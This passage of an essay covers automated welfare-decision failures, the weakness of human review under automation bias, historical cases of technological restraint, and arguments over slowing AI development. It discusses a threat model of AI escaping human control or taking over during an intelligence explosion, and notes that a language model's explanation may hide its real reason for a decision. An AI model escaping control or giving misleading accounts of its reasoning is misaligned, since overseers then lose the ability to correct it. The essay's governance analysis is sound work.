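|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Spread annual income evenly over the year | About 433,000 people | Over four years | A recipient's court case |
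| MiDAS | Treated mismatched records and silence as fraud | About 44,000 false findings | 22 months | The agency, after claimants sued |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Reclaimed everything for small errors; biased risk scores | Roughly 40,000 parents | Over a decade | Parents' lawyer, press and parliament |
| SyRI | Secret risk model | No reliable count | About five years | A court |
| A-level grades | Relied on each school's past results | Nearly 40% of predicted grades lowered | Four days | The education secretary and the regulator |

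### Why one reversal took four days and others took years

The A-level students all learned their grades on the same morning, and each had a teacher who could say what grade she had predicted. Their schools and parents supported them, and they had little time to secure their university places. Scotland had abandoned a similar method two days before the results came out, so ministers in London couldn't plausibly claim that reversal was impossible.

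Robodebt's victims each got a letter and had no easy way to know how many others had received one. Many assumed that the government was right or were ashamed to be accused. From 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney repeatedly ruled that averaging income couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and since the tribunal didn't publish these rulings, other recipients couldn't easily use them. When another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, went to court in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero, so the judge no longer had a debt to rule on.

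An office can also drop software more easily when it has something to replace it with. England had the teachers' predictions on file, so ministers could switch to them at once. The predictions were a flawed substitute. The share of A-level grades at A or A* jumped to about 38%, from about 25% a year earlier, and some students probably got places they wouldn't have won in an exam. Michigan's agency could return fraud cases to its staff, though they would decide fewer of them than the software had.

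All four governments were technically able to stop their software at any time but were unwilling to, sometimes because stopping was expensive. Australia had announced savings of A$1.7 billion from the package of checks that included Robodebt, so ministers who ended it would have had to find the money elsewhere. These cases give weak support to the idea that authority cannot be taken back once it is handed over, but they are good evidence that a government can keep a harmful system for years after people in that government know what is wrong.

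Stopping the software repairs only part of the damage. Michigan agreed to a US$20 million settlement with claimants in 2022, seven years after the automated findings stopped. Australia agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in Robodebt compensation. Parents who had lost their homes or marriages because of their debts could not get them back when the debts were cancelled.

We know about these five systems because someone exposed them. Other systems may never be exposed if their mistakes are smaller or affect people without a lawyer or a union, so the true average time to reversal is probably longer than the table indicates.

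The older systems also followed fixed rules or fairly simple statistics. Once Amato's lawyers had the figures, they could show Robodebt's mistake with basic arithmetic. An agent built on a language model might give a different answer if someone reworded the application, and its written explanation may not give the real reason for its decision. To prove that it treats one group unfairly, a lawyer might need to run hundreds of matched applications through it, which requires access that the office or its supplier could refuse. But an office that wants to find mistakes can now do so more easily than Australia could, by testing an agent on old cases before using it.

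### How well people check a machine's advice

Governments usually respond to such failures by promising that a person will review each decision. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded from the research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that a reviewer who can't catch the errors makes a bad system look acceptable and gives the agency someone to blame. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review.

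One reason for this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research, much of it on pilots and control rooms, and found that the bias affected experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions didn't reliably prevent it. People have limited attention, and checking a machine that is nearly always right seems a poor use of it.

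*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports a less gloomy result from three experiments in the Netherlands. The researchers gave participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Neither citizens nor 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm more than the expert. In one experiment, citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its supposed source. The civil servants didn't do this, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had just made them careful, in which case the effect may wear off.

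This doesn't show that the civil servants would have caught bad advice, because people can trust an algorithm and an expert equally and still trust both too much.

Language models make the problem harder because their mistakes come with fluent arguments. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and had them make diagnoses with ChatGPT's advice. Doctors who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice. The trial was small and used only written cases, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had more relevant training than most reviewers in a benefits office would get.

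Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School found a similar pattern in early 2026 with reasoning puzzles. Access to an AI assistant raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their results but didn't remove the harm from bad advice. These results are a reason not to count the human reviewer as a reliable safeguard, though not a reason to avoid AI, since a government whose software was right nine times in ten would still gain on average.

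Reviewers are better at catching software's mistakes when they have information the software lacks. Call screeners at a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score that was sometimes wrong because of a software fault. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had heard the allegations themselves and could look up the family's history. A clerk who sees only an AI-written summary and a recommendation has no independent information to check them against.

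Better software can also make a human reviewer worse at catching errors, even as it improves the overall results. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 recommendations a day. At first 10 are wrong, and she catches eight of them. After an upgrade only one is wrong, but because errors are rare, she catches only 30% of them. On average, 0.7 errors a day get past her instead of two, so the public is better off. Then a faulty update makes 10 recommendations a day wrong again. If she still catches 30%, seven get through every day, and the office discovers that her review had become unreliable long before.

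People also lose skills they don't use. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced the tool and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. But the doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months.

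An office could test its reviewers by occasionally planting a recommendation it knows to be wrong. If staff caught only 40 of 100 planted errors, managers would know that approvals meant little. The test would take a few hours a month, and it would keep staff alert because they would know there were mistakes to find.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a government can exempt its own decisions by passing such a law. Where the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

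Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2020, Ofqual maintained that its algorithm made no automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part in the process, although no teacher could change the grade the algorithm produced. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder to sustain in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a benefits office shouldn't be able to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends, but a claimant would have to prove that this was happening.

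Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the office using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

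These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported. Many governments will therefore choose their agents and write their contracts before they have to comply.

Even then, Article 14 will guarantee less than its wording suggests. A stop button satisfies the requirement that people can stop the system, but an office won't press it if thousands of claimants would go unpaid. An office could comply in full and still end up like the refund office, because neither law requires it to keep enough trained staff to decide urgent cases by hand or to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

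The White House budget office gave American federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards on AI uses with a high impact on the public, including testing, fail-safes and a way to appeal, or stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs kept 90 such uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The State Department retired one, though its spokesperson said it had decommissioned none. A few agencies appear to have missed the deadline, and an agency could avoid the rule by reclassifying a use as lower-impact. Still, officials withdrew several systems under a routine deadline, without a court case or a scandal.

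## Technologies that were held back, and for how long

American agencies gave up software they already had when they withdrew AI systems to meet the budget office's deadline. In an early version of the argument from inevitability, Vinge claimed that somebody somewhere will always build and use a useful technology. We can test this claim against history only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

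### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He reasons that progress in other fields keeps making a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

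The conjecture is weaker than it sounds. It sets no date, so a ban that held for 300 years wouldn't refute it. It also covers only what people will be able to do, and Bostrom adds that they may never use a capability they obtain. He allows that the conjecture could be false, for instance if research continues but people never develop some possible technology.

Calling restraint pointless requires the stronger claim that somebody will build the technology soon and that people will then use it. A single technology that people could have built or used to their advantage, but chose not to for decades, would refute the claim that this always happens.

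### Five cases

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory staff. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments. *Trust in Science* lists two types, those involving genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those involving DNA from animal viruses. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it.

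The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and concluded that the work should resume under strict rules. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks and a shower on the way out, and some required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. No law backed the rules, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold funding.

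Experience suggested that the danger from recombinant DNA research was small. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the revised rules of December 1978 shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions. The episode probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years, and scientists used the time to learn what they had wanted to know about the risks.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In December 2015, an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to use it in patients before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. Some countries still let laboratories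 edit embryos for research.

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui ignored all this. In November 2018 news broke that a woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, using forged ethics papers. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made such work a specific crime. No other case has come to light since, although in 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding to research the technique. The ban did not stop He Jiankui but has held for nearly everyone else, perhaps partly because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead.

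In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Kennedy called this a possibility and was trying to win support for a test ban, so the gap between his number and nine probably overstates what restraint achieved. But *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

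Under a treaty in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The United States also protected its allies, so they had less need for their own, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. But India, which never signed the treaty, tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The countries that already had nuclear weapons went on to build tens of thousands more.

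An earlier and more ambitious attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed when the Soviet Union rejected it. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once that system was running. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' warning that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

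Supersonic flight over land was held back even though the technology worked and was already in use. In 1964 the American government flew military jets over Oklahoma City to see how people would react to sonic booms. There were about eight booms a day for six months, and roughly a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. Concorde carried passengers to New York and Washington for decades, but had to slow to below the speed of sound before it reached the coast.

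The rule limited speed, not noise, so it would have barred even an airliner whose boom never reached the ground. This gave designers little reason to make supersonic aircraft quieter. The ban stood for 52 years until June 2025, when President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal it and write a noise standard. The ban is a limited example of restraint, because Concorde burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it anyway.

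The newest case is mirror life, which would consist of bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might not notice these. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*. They said that researchers should not make mirror bacteria, and funders should not pay for the work, without strong evidence that it would be safe. Adamala had been working towards such organisms herself and stopped. The two years of restraint since then prove little, because nobody could yet have made mirror bacteria, which the scientists thought were at least a decade away.

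| Technology | What people held back | What enforced it | How long it held | What ended or breached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Development: certain experiments | Scientists' own agreement, then NIH funding rules | Seven months, then strict rules for a few years | Evidence that the danger was small |
| Heritable genome editing | Deployment: pregnancies | National laws and professional norms | Since 2015 | He Jiankui's experiment, 2018 |
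| Nuclear weapons | Development by more countries | Treaty, inspections, alliances, control of materials | Since 1970 | India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built them |
| Supersonic flight over American land | Deployment: civil flights | One national regulator | 52 years | Presidential order to repeal, 2025 |
| Mirror life | Development: making mirror bacteria | Scientists' and funders' agreement | Since 2024 | No known breach |

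### What a list of such cases can prove

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people slow down valuable technologies all the time, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. She also mentions that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If restraint can last decades while so many people die of the disease, the pressure to develop useful things is weaker than the argument from inevitability requires. The example also shows that restraint can be a terrible mistake.

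Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says still need much more analysis. They include a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but nobody built, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

However, these lists include only successes, so they don't show how often attempts to hold back a technology succeed. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, for example, collects only cases in which people seemingly had a large incentive to pursue a technology and held back, and its researchers have investigated just three of them. Even if all of Maas's 160 cases are genuine, the success rate could be 80% or 1%, depending on whether people have seriously wanted to hold back 200 technologies or 16,000.

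Some cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. He accepts that motives are hard to separate. He also points to a bias towards undercounting restraint, because people forget the weapons that states planned but never built.

A fairer test would start from old forecasts, list every technology that experts then thought both dangerous and feasible, and see what became of each. Kennedy's warning is useful here because he made it before anyone knew how many countries would refrain. Until somebody runs such a test properly, the cases are good evidence that restraint can work, but not of how often it does.

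The other objection is that delaying a technology does not prevent it. Grace quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that if every powerful developer refrained from building dangerous AI, this "just delays this time limit". All five cases are compatible with that view and with Bostrom's conjecture. Grace suspects that people who argue this way treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all. The value of a delay depends partly on what people can learn during it, which *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models as an option to halt later.

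### How AI compares

The three longest-lasting restraints, on nuclear weapons, supersonic flight and gene-edited babies, have several things in common. Few organisations could do what was forbidden, and it was hard to hide for long, since inspectors can look for enrichment plants and people can hear a sonic boom. Private companies had little to gain from it, and enough people feared or disliked it to keep the rules in place. Genome editing fits this pattern least well, because many laboratories could attempt it and He Jiankui hid his work until after the birth.

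Production of the most advanced AI chips is even more concentrated than production of bomb material. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a plan that relies on this concentration. Governments would track chip production, move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and forbid training that uses more than a certain amount of computing. The plan would restrict only development, so people could go on using existing models.

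A finished AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy in an afternoon, whereas a country that steals the plans for a bomb still has to make the plutonium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, and inspectors would have to look for something the size of a server room. The proposal therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods, which is much harder to monitor than a chip factory.

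AI work is also harder to identify from the outside. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that a half-built nuclear power station is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Power use and chip sales reveal that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are doing.

Profit is the biggest difference between these cases and AI. AI Impacts studied geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Each could have been worth billions or trillions of dollars to society, but it wasn't clear that any company or official could have collected much of that value. AI Impacts calls this the main reason to doubt that these cases show people resisting a strong temptation. AI companies can collect a good deal of the value they create. Maas also notes in a Verfassungsblog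 essay that restraint was easier when a technology offered nothing until a long project was complete. Mirror bacteria fit that description, but AI companies earn money from every intermediate model.

Berg thought that a conference like Asilomar would fail on questions where economic self-interest had already taken hold. Commercial interest soon followed even in gene splicing. Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, the first company to exploit it, opened in 1976. Asilomar worked partly because it took place before the industry existed. It is too late for AI governance to do the same, because AI is already an industry.

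Shared fear could make up for some of this, as Grace shows with a simple game. Two countries each decide whether to build a dangerous technology, and a country that builds it loses 1 point. If only one builds it and nothing goes wrong, that country takes 10 points from the other. But if either country builds it, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each country loses 10 points.

If your rival holds back, building is worth

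10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p

which is positive only if p is below 45%. If your rival builds, you lose 10 points by holding back and 10p + 1 by building, so you should build unless p is above 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each country does best by doing whatever the other does.

Grace's numbers are illustrative, and the result changes a good deal if a catastrophe is much worse than losing to a rival. If a catastrophe is scored as a loss of 100 points instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. Two governments that both considered a catastrophe this bad could leave the technology alone at fairly modest levels of risk, without either wanting to cheat. But each would have to be confident that the other was also holding back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement lasts only while each country would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other.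 Better algorithms and hidden data centres shorten that time.

Maas listed public aversion among the features that seemed weak or absent for AI. He wrote in August 2022, before ChatGPT, and polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that public aversion has changed more since then than any other feature he listed. Public aversion also did the most to stop nuclear power in countries such as Italy, where voters turned against it after the Chernobyl accident.

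Advanced AI also differs from earlier technologies in how much harm one violation could do, even if most developers comply. He Jiankui's breach affected three children, and a tenth nuclear state would make the world more dangerous without ending it. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might threaten everyone, in which case a ban as successful as the one on edited babies would not be enough.

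Most of these difficulties concern development. Restricting deployment is more like the supersonic ban, which one regulator imposed on its own territory without asking any other country. Italy gave up nuclear power while neighboring France built dozens of reactors. A benefits office can likewise limit its own software without anyone monitoring chip production in Taiwan.

Limits on use can also slow a technology's development, as the speed limit did for quiet supersonic aircraft. AI Impacts makes the same point about nuclear power, which stopped getting cheaper in the usual way once countries built fewer plants. The effect on AI would probably be smaller, because AI companies can keep improving their models by using them in their own research, even if others, such as benefits offices, limit their use.

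## Whether restraint is worth it if human control will end

Even if the first three steps are right and human control will end, people would still have some say over how soon that happens and what they hand over first. Whether they should use it depends on what they could do with the extra time and what they would lose by waiting.

### The case that a few years hardly matter

The economics writer Noah Smith made the case against slowing down in November 2026 on his blog, Noahpinion. He argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will start at some level of capability, which AI will eventually reach. Halving the pace of progress would only move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. To prevent the explosion, countries would have to halt progress completely. Smith thinks they could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but he agrees with Vinge that they can't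 stop it.

Most people who favor a slowdown want time for alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims their makers intend. Smith accepts that this might work if AI kept improving steadily. But he argues that in an intelligence explosion, human researchers would immediately fall behind, and the superintelligent system would decide its own alignment.

Smith is right that delay alone achieves little. If nobody uses the five years well, people will face the same danger in 2037 that they would have faced in 2032. But halving the pace also doubles the time left to prepare, and research done beforehand could matter a great deal, even if people can contribute nothing once an intelligence explosion begins. The AI that starts the explosion will begin with whatever aims its makers gave it, and if it redesigns itself, those aims will probably influence the result. Smith himself wrote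 in another Noahpinion post that a slowdown could conceivably give people time for better alignment and tighter security at biological laboratories.

His argument is also only about how fast companies develop AI. It gives a benefits office no reason to let software refuse claims.

### Preparing for a handover

A woman who learns that she has dementia can sign a power of attorney while her mind is still sound enough. She chooses who will manage her affairs and what that person may not do. The next few months matter because she expects to lose control. If she didn't plan because she would lose control anyway, a stranger might end up managing her affairs and selling her house.

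People who expect AI to take over could prepare in a similar way. They could settle what the most powerful systems should aim at, who owns them, how everyone else will get an income, and which decisions a court or parliament must still approve. Some of these arrangements might not survive. But a system trained to respect them seems more likely to keep them than one whose makers never settled these questions.

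Call a handover bad if AI systems end up in charge with aims that people would reject. Suppose the risk of a bad handover is 20% today and each year of preparation cuts it by a tenth. After n years, the risk is

20% × 0.9ⁿ

Two years of preparation reduce the risk of disaster to 16.2%, and five years reduce it to 11.8%. Five years would therefore remove about 8 percentage points of risk without making human control permanent.

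The numbers are invented. Delay would not help if preparation didn't reduce the risk, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was roughly the situation in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. The models of the time were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

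Delay can also do harm if a less careful developer takes the lead. Suppose that a careful developer is certain to get there first if it doesn't wait, and that a careless rival would bring a 40% risk of a bad handover. By waiting two years, the careful developer reduces its own risk from 20% to 16.2%. If the chance that the rival overtakes it in that time is q, the overall risk becomes

(1 − q) × 16.2% + q × 40%

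This is below 20% only if q is less than about 16%.

| Years of delay | Risk if preparation cuts it by a tenth a year | Risk if preparation doesn't help | Delay pays, at a tenth a year, if the chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 9% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 20% | 16% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 20% | 39% |

A longer delay can tolerate a higher chance of being overtaken, but it also gives the rival more time to catch up.

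This calculation helps to explain a dispute over whether a company should stop even if its competitors won't. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks it should. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. He thinks Anthropic's plan is likely to end in catastrophe, though his advice would seem reckless if Anthropic were much safer than its rivals. If the careful developer's risk were 38% rather than 20%, a two-year delay would be worthwhile unless the chance of being overtaken exceeded 78%, because the careless rival would be hardly any worse. So the two sides may disagree more about how safe Anthropic is than about ethics. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a company that stopped might persuade others to stop.

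### What waiting costs

Some people will die waiting for treatments that AI could have found. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during the operation, but could also die while waiting for a better surgeon. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year.

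In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and they have 1,400. If it goes badly, which happens with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. That doesn't make a 97% risk sensible. It is only the point at which life expectancy breaks even, and it depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

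Bostrom then supposes that AI gets safer while people wait. In the handover example, assume that a bad handover is fatal and that each year of preparation cuts the risk by a tenth. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. If the handover happens today, she has an 80% chance of surviving it. If it happens in a year, she would have an 82% chance of surviving it, but only a 97.5% chance of living to see it. Her overall chance is then just under 80%, so she gains nothing by waiting. If preparation cut the risk by a quarter each year, the best time for the handover would be after three years, when her overall chance would be about 85%.

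The best delay is also a few years or none in most of Bostrom's own cases. The longest delays make sense when progress on safety is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and waiting achieves little if progress is very slow.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now. When he introduced the paper on an internet forum, he stressed that he had left out the aim of minimising the risk to humanity's survival, along with other factors that matter to an overall judgement. Including that aim makes an enormous difference, because ordinary deaths during the wait, though terrible, don't end humanity. Suppose the risk that something other than AI ends humanity is 0.1% a year. Another year's wait then improves humanity's chance of survival as long as it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the AI risk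 starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, that remains true for almost 30 years.

On the same figures, the best delay is therefore zero for someone who counts only the present generation and almost 30 years for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival. Better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about whose lives to count.

The 62 million deaths a year are also an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay could cause. Even a very effective new drug has to go through trials and reach patients, and Bostrom himself expects this to slow the benefits of systems just short of superintelligence. But delay would still do some harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and if he is even partly right, many people would be worse off for waiting.

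Bostrom mostly argues for speed, but his conclusion still does not support the fourth step. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, even though that is when it would be most tempting to skip restraint. During the pause, researchers could test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, so he expects safety to improve very fast for some weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

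### What companies and governments have offered

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the example above, Anthropic had decided that its chance of being overtaken was too high.

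By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. His essay, which links to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and shares its name, proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it couldn't use the slowdown to overtake the United States.

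OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Governments were less keen. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins", and a complaint in China's *Global Times* that Amodei wanted to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. But at the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it would probably embarrass a company but carries no penalty.

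On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a law to slow it down. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to accept audits and embedded evaluators, and the authorities could block a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

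The most original part of the plan is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after a big advance, a company couldn't use the new model to improve future ones, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version by itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) takes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Häggström criticizes it much more harshly. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits would delay the escape by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

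But a waiting period could matter most in the case that worries Smith. If one generation of models takes 180 days to develop, the next 90, the next 45 and so on, the first six generations take about 354 days, and infinitely many more fit into the following six days. If everyone worked at half speed, the whole explosion would still be over in two years. With a 90-day wait after each generation, the first six take about 894 days and every later one takes at least another 90, so the wait sets a maximum speed that halving the pace does not.

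This assumes that nobody makes progress during the wait. Staff and older models could continue the research, so the real delay would be shorter. Companies might also put off declaring a model finished, or make each generation a larger improvement over the last. The limit would hold only while people could enforce it.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if he wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. He said the delay had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security problems. If that figure is right, it is some evidence that developers can use a few weeks well. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions the delay because nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training begins. It points out that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

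Embedded evaluators could check such claims if they had enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them all the access that "employee-like" implies, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory tests and risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a level of capability they won't exceed until they can understand and monitor AI better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations.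 Perplexity is hard to dispute as a measure, but it could miss much of a model's capability, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control in the process. This directly rejects the fourth step, and it comes from one of the companies most likely to make the first step come true. But the statement is easy to make before anyone has set a limit that would require OpenAI to give something up.

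Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, is wary of restrictions on using AI to improve AI. On his blog, Hyperdimensional, he argues that a ban on weak recursion would hold back medicine and make AI less safe, since companies rely on AI to monitor agents, secure their computers and study alignment. But he wants laws to ensure that people keep practical control over AI companies, and he supports embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of incidents. A waiting period that exempted safety research would avoid some of the harms he describes, but someone would have to decide which research qualifies, because the same research often makes models both safer and more capable.

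Musk suggested an easier form of restraint. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would help against criminals who want to misuse those capabilities, but would do little about a model that is already helping to build its successor inside the company.

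### Limits on use, and the value of being able to go back

A public agency can limit its own software without waiting for rivals to agree or delaying a cancer drug, but it will have trouble knowing which limits to set.

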